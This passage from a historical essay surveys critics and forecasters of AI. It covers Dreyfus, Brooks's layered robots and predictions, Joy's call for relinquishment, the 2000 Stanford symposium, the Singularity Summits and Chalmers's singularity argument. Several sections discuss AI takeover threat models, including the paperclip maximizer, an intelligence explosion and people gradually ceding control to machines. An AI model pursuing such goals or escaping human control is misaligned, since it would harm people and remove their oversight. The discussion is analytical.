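For each word, the model calculates a score for every word it can draw on, and a formula turns these scores into weights that add up to one. Suppose that, for "one" in "Ben already has one", the model gives "kite" a score of 2, "party" 1 and "brother" 0. The formula then gives "kite" 67 per cent of the weight, "party" 24 and "brother" 9. The model makes many such calculations in parallel, using numbers it learned in training. Nobody has to write a rule for choosing what is relevant, or a further rule for choosing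 that rule, so the model avoids the endless series of rules that defeated frames.

Dreyfus was partly right. He had said that explicit rules would not capture common sense and that nobody could write down a theory of everyday life for a computer to use, and the programs that now come closest to common sense use neither. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) still cites him for the point that human thought belongs to a shifting context that fixed rules cannot fully capture. But a language model runs on a digital computer and carries out a formal procedure at every step, and Dreyfus had doubted that such a machine could come this close to common sense.

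Shakeri accepts that attention appears to solve the mechanical problem, but denies that this answers Dreyfus. He argues that a model calculates which words are relevant without caring about any of them. It can assign 60 per cent confidence to one interpretation and 40 per cent to another, he says, but cannot recognise that some situations call for commitment instead of a probability. If recognising such situations means responding to them sensibly, researchers can test whether models do so. If it means having something at stake, no performance test will settle the matter, and the objection becomes much like Searle's. Dreyfus's own case was stronger because it predicted failures that people could observe.

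*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) does connect the missing concern with a visible failure. It argues that models invent false statements because they imitate the connections between words without living in the world the words describe. This would explain why a model can invent a book title as fluently as it gives a real one. But if this is the cause, better training or letting a model look things up should not help much. To the extent that these measures reduce the errors, part of the cause must be something else.

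The success of language models is hardest to reconcile with the claim that a network needs a human body to generalise as people do. The models have no hunger or fear of injury, yet they usually continue a sequence or a story in ways that people find reasonable. The match is far from complete, since they also make mistakes that no person would. A defender of Dreyfus can say that the models get their sense of what matters from text written by people with bodies, and from human trainers who rank answers. That is probably correct, but it means a machine can get much of human common sense second-hand. The brothers had considered a network that learns from its own experience and one that learns what its trainer specifies, but not one that learns from much of what people have written. Such a network has the least to learn from for skills that people seldom put into words, such as tying a shoelace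 or carrying a full cup across a crowded room.

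## Brooks's objections from robotics

Brooks shared Dreyfus's view that intelligence depends on having a body, but he reached it by building robots. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he denied that Heidegger had inspired him and said his reasons were purely engineering ones. He also had no doubt that machines could think, since he believed people are machines. "I am a machine. So are you," he wrote in *I, Rodney Brooks, am a robot* (2008). If scientists learn the rules that govern the brain, he argued, engineers should in principle be able to reproduce them in silicon and steel. He expected the result to have real intelligence, emotions and even consciousness.

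Searle also called the brain a machine, but he thought that following the right rules would never be enough to produce a mind. Dreyfus doubted that a digital computer could reach human ability, whereas Brooks ran his robots on ordinary digital chips. Brooks therefore had no objection in principle to what Vinge and Kurzweil predicted, but he objected to their dates, to the idea of a sudden break, and to the assumption that faster computers would supply whatever was missing.

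Brooks built his first AI machine, a computer that played tic-tac-toe flawlessly, when he was twelve, according to Salon's *Flesh, robots and God* (2002), an interview about his book *Flesh and Machines*. As a researcher he came to think that games were the wrong place to start.

### Layers instead of a central model

Most mobile robots of the early 1980s followed the methods of symbolic AI. They used sensors to build a model of the room, planned a route through the model, and only then set off. If somebody moved a chair in the meantime, the plan was wrong. Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, proposed doing without the model because "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot only has to sense the right things often enough. When critics complained that his robots could not do some intellectual task, he replied that nobody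 should dismiss an elephant's intelligence just because it doesn't play chess.

In the 1991 paper, Brooks compared researchers who begin with human reasoning to engineers of the 1890s who ride in the cabin of a Boeing 747. The engineers go home knowing that flight is possible and start copying the seats and windows.

Brooks called his alternative the subsumption architecture. Engineers build the control system in layers, each connecting sensors to motors and producing its own behaviour. They test one layer until it works, then leave it unchanged and add the next. Genghis, a one-kilogram, six-legged robot, gained its abilities one layer at a time.

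| Step | Sensors used | What Genghis could then do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Stand up |
| 2 | None | Walk, without sensing the ground |
| 3 | Force sensors | Let its legs give way to rough ground |
| 4 | Force sensors | Lift its legs over obstacles |
| 5 | Tilt sensor | Stop giving way when the tilt of its body made that unhelpful |
| 6 | Whiskers | Lift its feet over obstacles that the whiskers touched |
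| 7 | Infrared sensors | Walk only when a person was present |
| 8 | Infrared sensors | Follow the person, by changing how far some of its legs swung back |

Genghis had no central record of its position, or even of where any one leg was. The two motors on each leg received messages from different parts of the network. A higher layer took control by blocking a lower layer's messages or replacing them with its own. In most of Brooks's robots, a block lasted only 0.08 seconds unless the higher layer kept sending messages, so the lower layer's behaviour returned soon after the higher layer stopped.

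Another robot, Herbert, wandered around the laboratory's offices and collected empty soda cans from people's desks. Its behaviours did not send messages to one another. One of them steered the robot until its arm faced a can. The arm started to move when sensors on the wheels showed that the robot had stopped, without any signal that a can was there. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. A person could therefore hand Herbert a can, and it would carry on as if it had found the can itself.

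The approach also worked outside the laboratory. In 1997 NASA let Sojourner, a rover with a control system of this general kind, drive itself on Mars in the last phase of its mission. Brooks co-founded iRobot, which sold the Roomba vacuum cleaner and made military robots. According to *Rodney Brooks Keynote at Singularity Summit* (Lamis, 2007), iRobot had sold more than 2.5 million household robots by September 2007. About a thousand of its PackBots, which soldiers used against roadside bombs, were in the field.

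### Where the layered robots stalled

Brooks hoped that the same method would lead from insects to people, and the timetable of evolution encouraged him. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and insects 450 million years ago, but writing is less than 5,000 years old. He inferred that language and reason must be fairly simple once a creature can move about, sense its surroundings and survive. He cited Moravec, who had also argued that mobility and sharp vision are a necessary basis for intelligence, although Moravec became one of the main proponents of the singularity.

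The evolutionary timetable shows how long natural selection took, which is a poor measure of how hard something is to engineer. Reasoning may have evolved late because few animals benefited from it. Brooks considered the possibility that symbols were the key invention and that progress was quick once they had evolved. He rejected it because robots that relied on symbols performed worse than his own, but he was comparing how well the robots got around, which his were designed to do.

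Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, agreed that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but he thought that a creature without concepts is limited in what it can do. Herbert, for instance, could not have chosen to leave the cans for a cleaner who was coming the next morning. The robot had no representation of a cleaner or of tomorrow, and it could not sense either from the office floor.

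In 1990, Brooks listed several unsolved problems with his approach. He did not yet know how to get more than about a dozen behaviours to cooperate, and engineers had to design each behaviour and each connection by hand. This work grows quickly, because 12 behaviours form 66 pairs that could interfere, and 100 form 4,950. Training a neural network avoids much of this work by adjusting all the connections together, but Brooks said his approach had nothing to do with neural networks.

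In the 1990s his group moved on to humanoid robots, including Kismet, a mechanical head that responded to people with facial expressions. Brooks (2002), in *Beyond Computation*, said that he changed subjects every nine years or so and had left humanoids in 2001 to study how living matter differs from non-living matter. Artificial Human Companions, a website with a history of the subsumption architecture, describes Brooks as disappointed in a 2016 interview, in which he said that "not much progress was made."

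### Something missing from models of life

Brooks's new subject gave him an argument that none of the other critics had made. Brooks (2001), in *The relationship between matter and life*, an essay for the journal Nature, observed that programs predict the behaviour of fluids, planets and nuclear explosions accurately, but that models of living things never work as well as the originals. He considered four explanations:

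- Researchers have a few settings wrong.
- The models contain the right ideas but are still too simple.
- Computers are too slow.
- The models leave out something fundamental that nobody has thought of.

He thought the first two unlikely and gave most of his attention to the last. Programmers who didn't know about mass could simulate elastic balls that fell correctly, and the mistake would show only when the balls collided. Models of life might have a similar gap. The missing piece could be new physics, as Penrose had proposed for consciousness, or a mathematical idea no more mysterious than computation. Scientists from a society without computers would probably fail to understand a working one until they had invented the idea of computation themselves, although a good mathematician of the late nineteenth century could have learned it in a few days.

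If Brooks was right, Kurzweil's plan to copy the brain could fail even with perfect scans, because modellers would not know which features mattered. Vinge conceded in 2008 that such a deep mistake about the nature of thought could be a "showstopper", although he added that the relevant research went well beyond formal computation.

Later progress in perception mostly supported the explanations Brooks had ranked lower. His example of a wrong setting was that neural networks might work better with five layers of units than with the usual three, but he doubted this because somebody would probably have stumbled on the right combination already. In 2012 a network with eight layers won the leading image recognition contest by a wide margin, using fast graphics chips and more than a million labelled photographs. Brooks had said that general object recognition, separating objects from their background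 and reading facial expressions might depend on the undiscovered principle. Neural networks can now do all three, mostly because researchers developed methods they already had in the 1980s.

His prediction about the board game Go was more accurate. He said that even a computer as powerful as the brain would not play it well by brute-force search alone, and the program that beat a leading professional in 2016 used neural networks to narrow the search.

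In the abstract for a talk called *Living Machines* (2002), Brooks wrote that people roughly know how a bacterium works but have no real idea how to build a living machine. They still have no real idea how to build one that feeds, repairs and reproduces itself as a bacterium does. But Good's argument requires only a machine that can design better machines, and such a machine need not be alive.

### A period, not an event

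In September 2007 Brooks gave the keynote at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, organised by the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which was sympathetic to the idea. He proposed thinking of the singularity as a period rather than an event. *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007* (Corwin, 2007) recounts his example of the eighteenth-century Parisians who watched the first hot-air balloons and had no basis for worrying about aircraft noise or crowded skies. Brooks used it to argue that placing a future superintelligence in today's world is a mistake, because the world will have changed by the time anyone can build one.

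Brooks also dismissed the idea that a mind might emerge by accident, which he found about as plausible as accidentally building a 747 in the back yard. He was objecting to one of Vinge's four routes, in which a large network might "wake up". Language models have since shown that the comparison is too simple. Their developers deliberately trained them to predict text and then found that they could also translate and write programs, whereas aircraft engineers usually know what an aeroplane can do before they build it.

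In the IEEE Spectrum essay of June 2008, Brooks explained why he expected gradual change. Ordinary economic and social pressures would lead companies to invent, improve and sell ever more capable systems, one generation after another. He strongly suspected that machines with minds recognisably like ours would not arrive before 2030. They would first need four abilities:

- the object recognition of a two-year-old;
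- the language of a four-year-old;
- the manual dexterity of a six-year-old;
- the social understanding of an eight-year-old.

Brooks thought that achieving all four might take ten years or a hundred. Eighteen years later, current systems recognise objects in photographs and use language well enough that few people would call either one the main obstacle. Social understanding is harder to judge, since models can explain what the characters in a written story believe and want, but an eight-year-old also has to deal with other children in person. Dexterity has advanced least. Brooks became more pessimistic about the date, writing in a 2018 essay that human-level AI might take a hundred years or more of concerted effort.

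Gradual change does not rule out an intelligence explosion. Even in Yudkowsky's four-year scenario, computing power rises through every intermediate level before the runaway. Brooks's account of commercial progress explains why there may be no single dramatic moment, but it does not establish a minimum time for the change. To establish one, he would have needed evidence that each improvement remains hard to make even when machines do the research.

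Brooks did not expect machines to take over. In *Flesh and Machines* and again in 2008, he predicted that people would stay a step ahead by building the same technologies into their own heads and bodies, as people with electronic hearing implants had already begun to do. His own view of how slowly hardware spreads makes this doubtful, because a brain implant needs safety trials and a surgeon for every user, while a company can copy an improved program to millions of computers in a day.

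### When trends and performances mislead

Brooks used exponential trends himself. In the 2007 keynote, according to Lamis, he showed a robot cart from 1978 that took six hours to travel 20 metres. He pointed out that Stanley, the Stanford car that won a desert race for driverless vehicles in 2005, had finished the course in about the same time. The race was 212 kilometres long, so the distance covered in that time had doubled roughly every two years.

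He also gave a formula for the storage in a 400-dollar iPod, Apple's portable music player:

gigabytes = 10 × 2^(year − 2003).

This comes to about 10,000 gigabytes in 2013, which Brooks estimated would hold the contents of the Library of Congress, and 1.3 million gigabytes in 2020, enough for every film ever made.

Ten years later, in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, Brooks used the iPod to warn against assuming that exponential trends will continue. Its storage had reached 160 gigabytes in 2007, as the formula predicted. By 2017 the trend implied about 160,000 gigabytes, but the largest iPhone then on sale held 256. Brooks argued that an exponential can end because of a physical limit or because nobody has a good reason to pay for more. The trend in driving had the second kind of limit. Stanley averaged about 30 kilometres per hour, so after two more doublings, in about 2009,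 a car would reach motorway speed, and few people would want it to go much faster.

Kurzweil could answer that a new method took over. By 2017 a phone could play tens of millions of songs over the internet without storing them. People got what the storage trend had led them to expect, but anyone who had used it to predict the phone's memory would have been wrong by a factor of 600.

Brooks also warned in the 2017 essay that people judge one another's abilities from a single performance, and that this habit misleads them when they apply it to machines. If a person says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, listeners assume that the speaker also knows roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether anyone can eat one. Brooks pointed out that programs which could write the same caption had no chance of answering such questions.

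The Frisbee example is out of date, since current models that accept images can easily answer such questions. The advice is still good, because an observer can use it to decide what to test. A program that passes a medical examination has shown that it can answer examination questions, but a hospital would have to test it on the rest of a doctor's work to find out whether it can do that too. When a system succeeds on many such related tasks, Brooks's distinction no longer counts against it.

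Brooks also warned against treating future technology as magic. He imagined showing Isaac Newton a smartphone. Newton was brilliant, but he could not have explained the device, so he would have had no idea what it could not do. Brooks thought that people talk about future superintelligence in the same way, crediting it with any power their argument requires, and that nobody can refute such claims. This is a good reason to demand a mechanism from people who predict miracles, and equally from anyone who confidently predicts that such a machine will be harmless.

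### Slow hardware and fast software

Brooks had spent decades selling robots, and he thought forecasters badly underestimated how long it takes to put machines to work. A 2017 news story claimed that robots would take most jobs in groundskeeping and maintenance within ten to twenty years. Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017) quotes his reply that no robots were doing those jobs and that there had been no realistic demonstrations of robots that could. He noted that even new factories still relied on a type of electronic controller introduced in 1968.

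In 2018 Brooks told the interviewer Russ Roberts about a report that driverless taxis had arrived in Tokyo (Econlib's *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence*). He said the service turned out to be one taxi, which made four round trips a day on the same route with a person in the driver's seat.

Part of the reason is cost. In slides for a talk in France, Brooks estimated that the computing a dollar buys grows by 45 per cent a year, which makes computing about forty times cheaper in a decade. He treated the cost of mechanical parts separately, because motors and gears do not get cheaper at that rate. If they make up half the price of a robot, even free computing would only halve the robot's price.

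Brooks returned to the subject in August 2026 with *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, arguing that people make outrageously wrong predictions because they jump between the time scales on which technologies develop and spread. He puts the time from a new research idea to a solid laboratory demonstration at ten to twenty years. In an earlier post, *Deployment at scale takes decades*, he had noted that one of his own contributions, to a field now central to drones and farm robots, took thirty years to start becoming practical.

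This is a strong argument against forecasts that robots will soon do most physical work, but it has much less force against Good and Vinge. The process they described takes place in research and design, and a program that improves programs does not have to wait for robots. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni had made a related point in the early 1990s in *Intelligence without Robots*, his reply to Brooks. He argued that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient for AI research. A program that works inside an operating system or a database also has to act in a real environment that changes without warning, and experiments on it are cheaper and easier than experiments on a robot.

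Software also spreads much faster than Brooks's factory equipment. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT, the language model OpenAI released in November 2022, had 100 million users about two months later. The users already owned the computers and telephones they needed. Hardware still sets some limits, because training larger models requires chips, data centres and power stations that take time to build.

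Brooks's belief that intelligence has to begin with a body faces the same difficulty as Dreyfus's, because language models gained broad abilities without one. Brooks had told the writer Martin Ford that nobody had built anything nearly as good as an insect, so he was not afraid of superintelligence "showing up anytime soon". No robot yet matches a bee at flying, finding food and getting home on a tiny amount of energy. But machines have overtaken most people at some intellectual tasks, so not every kind of intelligence has to match an insect's abilities first.

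Brooks's view holds up better as an account of robots, which need the physical skills that people seldom put into words.

### Robots in 2026 and Brooks's latest views

Most working robots still do narrow tasks. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024 and about 4.7 million in operation, most of them arms and other machines that repeat set movements in factories. Household robots are mainly vacuum cleaners. iRobot sold tens of millions of them before cheaper competitors overtook it, and filed for bankruptcy protection in December 2025.

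Waymo, a sister company of Google, said in early 2026 that its driverless taxis were giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. The slow progress to this point supports Brooks on timing. In his Nature essay, he described an automated vehicle that had crossed the United States in the 1990s with no human control for 98 per cent of the way. The remaining 2 per cent was about 90 kilometres of a journey of some 4,500, and engineers took another quarter of a century to offer the public rides without a driver. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, his latest yearly review of his forecasts, Brooks (2026) thinks that only Waymo and Amazon's Zoox now matter to whether self-driving cars succeed in the United States. He would judge them by how often a human has to intervene.

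Humanoid robots attract the boldest claims. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 of them in 2025, roughly one for every forty industrial robots installed the year before. Several models can run, dance and turn somersaults, but progress on useful work has been slower. The American company Figure reported in late 2025 that its robots had spent months loading sheet metal parts at a BMW factory, which is useful but repetitive work.

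Elon Musk said in October 2025 that Optimus, the humanoid robot his company Tesla is developing, could probably be five times as productive as a person over a year because it can work around the clock (Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way*). A year has 8,760 hours and a full-time employee works about 1,800 of them, so the claim assumes that the robot works as fast as a person and almost never stops for charging or repairs. Musk also expects Optimus to be an excellent surgeon.

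Brooks thinks the enthusiasm for humanoids is doomed, as Fernholz reports in *He's the Godfather of Modern Robotics*, a New York Times profile. He told Fernholz that people see the human form and expect the robot to do everything a human can. He gave his technical reasons in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, a September 2025 essay. Companies hope that neural networks will learn to use hands by watching videos of people at work, as language models learned from text. But a video does not record what the fingertips feel, and people depend on touch when they handle things. Researchers have huge collections of text, speech and pictures but nothing comparable for touch.

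Brooks also warned people to keep well away from full-size humanoids that walk, because of the energy in a fall. A robot twice as tall as another of the same shape weighs eight times as much and falls twice as far, so it hits the ground with sixteen times the energy. Small demonstration models are therefore weak evidence of whether a large one would be safe in a kitchen.

Brooks predicts that robot hands will remain pathetic compared with human ones over the ten years to January 2036. He is less dismissive of language models, which he expects to be useful once engineers surround them with mechanisms that keep them from doing stupid or dangerous things. He thinks most of those mechanisms have yet to be invented.

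The prediction about hands is the riskier of the two, because it resembles his doubt in 2001 that adding a few more layers to neural networks would suddenly make them work much better. Robotics companies are now paying people to operate robots by remote control to collect the missing data, and some are fitting sensors to the robots' fingertips. If hands improve quickly as the recordings accumulate, Brooks will again have mistaken a shortage of data for a need for new ideas.

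## From Bill Joy's warning to Chalmers's argument

Brooks expected people to stay ahead of their machines, and Searle and Dreyfus wrote little about what would happen if people fell behind. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, took up that question in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), published in Wired magazine in April 2000. He accepted that intelligent robots might be possible by 2030 and argued that people should give up some of the research leading to them.

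### Joy's case for relinquishment

Joy traced his unease to a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998. He was talking with Searle after a technology conference when Kurzweil joined them and resumed an argument he and Searle had been having on a panel that day. Kurzweil said that people would become robots or merge with them. Searle answered that this couldn't happen because robots couldn't be conscious. Joy was rightly not reassured, because a robot doesn't need to be conscious to compete with people or harm them.

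Joy had expected Moore's law to fail around 2010. Then, in 1999, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that circuits made of single molecules had become practical. Joy concluded that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, an increase that would take a doubling every eighteen months for thirty years. He also thought it quite likely that engineers could build assemblers, machines that make products molecule by molecule, within twenty years. He was too optimistic about both technologies. Silicon chips still dominate in 2026, and nobody has built a general-purpose assembler.

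Joy most feared self-replication. A bomb explodes only once, but a microbe or tiny robot that doubled in number every hour would have about a billion copies after thirty hours, if it found enough material. He also thought small groups could misuse genetics, nanotechnology and robotics with knowledge alone, whereas nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large plants.

Joy found a slower danger in a passage that Kurzweil had quoted from Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people. Kaczynski argued that people would hand over one decision after another because the machines' decisions gave better results, until society was too complex for people to run and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. This could happen without any machine rebelling, so even the docile machine that Good hoped for would not remove the danger. Moravec had described a similar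 outcome in a completely free market, where robot industries would compete for matter and energy until people could no longer afford to live. He thought governments could tax the robots' output to support people.

Joy rejected technical defences. Drexler had proposed a shield of nanomachines to act as an immune system for the biosphere, but Joy objected that the shield might attack the biosphere itself. He saw only one realistic alternative, which he called relinquishment. He argued that people should limit the most dangerous technologies by restricting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which led to an international convention in 1972.

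The history of that convention is less encouraging than Joy suggested. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme, and the convention had no inspection system that might have exposed the violation. Joy did call for verification on an unprecedented scale, because private companies were developing the new technologies. He acknowledged that inspectors would have to distinguish forbidden work from legitimate work, but did not explain how they could do this for software.

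Brown and Duguid, two writers on technology and society, compared Joy's article to the nuclear forecasts of the 1950s. Enthusiasts had predicted a small reactor in every home, while pessimists expected the apocalypse. Neither happened. The failure of both predictions is a good reason to distrust forecasts that consider only the technology, but it is weaker evidence that the danger was imaginary, since fear of nuclear war was one reason governments tried to prevent it.

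Kurzweil agreed that the technologies were dangerous. Joy quoted his estimate that humanity had "a better than even chance of making it through". In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil answered that giving up whole fields would deprive people of cures, require a totalitarian state to enforce, and drive the research underground. He supported narrower limits, such as a ban on nanomachines that can replicate in the natural environment, and pointed out that defenders had so far kept up with computer viruses. That comparison is weak because, as Joy had already explained, a computer virus can at worst disable a machine or a network. People can repair that damage and learn from it, but they might not survive the first failure with a self-replicating microbe.

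### The Stanford symposium on spiritual robots

On 1 April 2000 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, brought Joy, Kurzweil and six others to Stanford University to discuss whether spiritual robots would replace humanity by 2100. According to Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), an audience member's report, 700 to 800 people came. Hofstadter told them that he had stacked the panel with people open to the idea that minds could exist in materials other than brain tissue, because he did not want another debate about whether AI could be conscious.

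Craig Kaplan's notes on the talks, in Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls* (2000), show how far the speakers differed about the danger.

| Speaker | Position |
|---|---|
| Hofstadter | Disaster could come from clever machines that displace people or from mindless nanomachines that consume the planet |
| Ray Kurzweil | Communication over the internet can work as an immune system against misuse |
| Bill Joy | Relinquishment is the only realistic approach |
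| Hans Moravec | The technologies are too easy to develop for relinquishment to work |
| Ralph Merkle, nanotechnologist | Research saves lives and corrects misinformation, and bad people will get the technology anyway |
| Kevin Kelly, editor at Wired | Robots are humanity's children, and people should train them to be good citizens |
| John Holland, computer scientist | Software is not improving as fast as chips, and the main thing is to avoid mistakes that nobody can undo |
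| John Koza, computer scientist | Evolving programs that match people takes enormous computing power |

The remaining speaker, the astronomer Frank Drake, talked about the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.

Moravec gave the fullest reply to Joy, in a talk transcribed in organism.earth's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* He compared the new technologies to dynamite. Anyone can learn to make it, and some people use it to kill, but societies have developed ways to cope. An engineered disease might do considerable damage, he said, but then perhaps a thousand times more people would work on a defence than had worked on creating it. He put the chance of stopping the research at "essentially zero", because it needed no special materials and gave every company that pursued it an advantage.

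Joy and Moravec drew opposite conclusions from the premise that anyone could develop these technologies. Joy thought this made them too dangerous to pursue, while Moravec thought it meant that nobody could stop people from pursuing them. Both may have been right. Moravec's immune system works only if enough people survive the first attack to build a defence, so Holland's test is better than the comparison with dynamite. A society can learn by trial and error from accidents it can recover from, but it needs to take precautions against the others.

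Joy asked Merkle whether nanotechnology was mainly offensive or defensive, and the Ceptual Institute's reporter thought Merkle dodged the question. The question was reasonable, since Merkle had recommended sorting technologies this way, with castles as an example of a defensive one. Late in the afternoon, Kurzweil read out a mock press release in which Joy stopped developing all hardware and software because it might harm the world. Half an hour later, Kurzweil conceded that unrestrained research on everything would be naive and that some caution was probably wise.

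Koza tried to measure how far computers were from matching a human mind. He estimated that a brain has about 10¹² connections, each able to act a thousand times a second, so one "brain-second" is 10¹⁵ operations. His programs, which evolve solutions by keeping and recombining the best attempts, had begun to match human designers on some problems when a run used one to three brain-seconds. A year of one brain's activity is over 31 million brain-seconds. Each run solved only one narrow problem, though, and Koza thought that evolving anything equivalent to a human mind would take far more computation.

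Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines* noted that the speakers disagreed about dates and dangers, but that none seemed to expect Moore's law to stop holding. Their agreement is weak evidence that it would continue, because Hofstadter had chosen speakers likely to share that view.

### How Hofstadter changed his mind

At the first Singularity Summit in 2006, Hofstadter called for serious scientific attention to the subject. *Is the singularity near?* (2006), an attendee's account, calls the need for more rigorous discussion his best point. In 2008 he told IEEE Spectrum that he doubted the singularity would happen in the next couple of centuries. But Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future* quotes an interview from that year in which he said that Kurzweil's future "certainly would spell the end of human life".

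By 2023 Hofstadter no longer thought that computers would take centuries to rival people. In an interview included in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning and AI* (2023), he recalls that the computers of his youth were so rigid that a single typing error ruined a program. Making such machines behave fluidly had seemed "infinitely far away". He had never doubted that computers could in principle rival people, and their successes at chess, Go, translation and conversation convinced him that they soon would. He told the interviewer that part of him expected this in five years and part of him in twenty. He found the prospect terrifying and said that he thought about it every day.

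His change of mind deserves some weight because he had long criticised language models and did not want to be wrong. But he gave no method for his estimates of five or twenty years, so the interview is better evidence that these systems exceeded his expectations than that his new dates are right. He was also surprised that deep thought could come from a network whose signals travel in only one direction. Signals do travel one way while the model calculates each word, but the model then uses that word as input for the next, so a long answer involves many passes through the network.

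### The Singularity Summits and the IEEE issue

Joy had mainly feared what people might do with dangerous technology, while the Summits gave more attention to a machine that pursues the wrong goal by itself. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page names Kurzweil, the investor Peter Thiel and MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, as founders of the conference. Yudkowsky had helped start the institute in 2000 to bring about superhuman AI sooner, but he came to think it would be extremely dangerous unless its builders first worked out how to give it good goals.

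The first Summit took place at Stanford in May 2006. Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford* quotes an organiser's publicist who counted more than 1,800 filled seats and another 1,000 people on the waiting list. According to the *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*, Bostrom spoke on AI and existential risks, meaning risks to the survival or long-term future of humanity. In 2003 he had illustrated the problem of wrong goals with a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips. If it were powerful enough, it might turn the whole planet into paper clips, even though it had no hostility towards people and nobody had intended any harm.

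The programme also included critics such as Bill McKibben, an environmental writer who opposed much of the technology and gave a talk called "Being good enough". Sebastian Thrun, head of Stanford's AI laboratory, described the driverless car Stanley and said little about the singularity. The attendee who admired Hofstadter's talk considered Thrun and Kurzweil the most rigorous speakers, but still saw little science in the singularity. Brooks gave the keynote the following year.

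In June 2008 IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of a large engineering society, devoted a special issue to the singularity. Its editors and readers disagreed even about what the contributors had concluded. One reader, in *IEEE Spectrum issue on the Singularity* (2008), found much scepticism, mainly about immortality, mind uploading and runaway AI. Another, jbcarr83 (2008), in *IEEE Special Report On the Singularity*, thought most of the articles said the singularity would happen.

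Both readings are understandable, because the contributors answered different questions. The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi argued that machines could be conscious if their parts integrated information in the right way. In the same issue of *IEEE Spectrum* (2008), the science writer John Horgan admitted that at 54 he would love to believe in the singularity. But he argued that neuroscientists do not know the code in which the brain represents thoughts and memories, so nobody could copy a mind into a computer any time soon. Brooks expected intelligent machines but no sudden break, while Vinge listed signs that the singularity was on its way.

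The physicist Richard Jones criticised the nanotechnology behind both Kurzweil's brain-scanning robots and Joy's fears of runaway replicators. At the nanoscale, he argued, parts stick together and water molecules constantly jostle them. Living cells cope by using soft components that exploit the jostling, whereas Drexler's designs resemble tiny, rigid factory machines. If Jones was right, Kurzweil's timetable was too fast, and one of Joy's worst dangers was much further away. His argument did not apply to engineered diseases, which use existing biological machinery.

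Hanson's article estimated that the economic output of hunter-gatherers doubled about every quarter of a million years, that of farmers every 900 years, and that of industrial societies every fifteen years. Growth had sped up about 250-fold at the first transition and 60-fold at the second. Another jump of similar size would make the economy double every three weeks to three months, and Hanson thought machines that could replace human workers might cause it. Two transitions are a very small sample, and the figure for the first depends on guesses about prehistoric output. Still, the argument gives a reason to take fast growth seriously without assuming that any single machine becomes all-powerful.

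The magazine also asked well-known technologists when they expected a singularity. Gordon Moore, whose observation about transistors had inspired much of the forecasting, answered "never".

Believers and sceptics did talk to each other. The Kurzweil Library's *Intel CTO and Ray Kurzweil Among Visionaries Headlining Singularity Summit 2008* lists Horgan and the magazine's executive editor, Glenn Zorpette, as speakers alongside Vinge, Kurzweil, Minsky and Yudkowsky.

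### The Asilomar panel of 2009

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main scientific society in the field, responded a few months later with a panel on long-term AI futures. The AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up the panel and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had agreed on precautions for genetic engineering in 1975.

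The panel had about two dozen members, most of them leading AI researchers. They included Thrun; Etzioni, who had argued with Brooks about robots; and Waltz, one of the few people in the 1980s to publish a date for human-level machines. Others were Margaret Boden, Barbara Grosz, Tom Dietterich, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Manuela Veloso. One group covered the pace of progress and concerns about control, another covered disruptions expected sooner, and a third covered ethics and law.

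In an interim report that August, the chairs described overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and a large-scale loss of control. But the members agreed that more research on how to understand and verify what complex systems might do would be valuable, to reduce unexpected behaviour. Some also recommended research to define an intelligence explosion more precisely and work out how likely its different forms are. They saw nearer problems in privacy, criminal uses of AI, and legal responsibility for what automated systems do.

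The panel's short report is good evidence of what leading researchers believed in 2009, but it did not give their reasons in enough detail for anyone to check them. It also suggested telling the public that the more radical outcomes were unlikely, which was rather premature because some members were asking for research on how likely those outcomes were. The recommendation on verification has held up better, because people need to know what a powerful system will do even if there is no intelligence explosion and its successor is only slightly better.

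### Chalmers's argument in premises

Good had proposed the intelligence explosion in a single paragraph, and the Asilomar panel's doubts about it were not much longer. David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher known for his work on consciousness, wanted to state the argument as a series of premises that critics could dispute one at a time. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), he used "AI" for machines at least as intelligent as an ordinary person, "AI+" for machines more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for machines as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

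1. There will be AI before long, unless something prevents it.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, unless something prevents it.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, unless something prevents it.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long, unless something prevents it.

Chalmers's timing is much looser than Vinge's or Kurzweil's. In his argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years of writing, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

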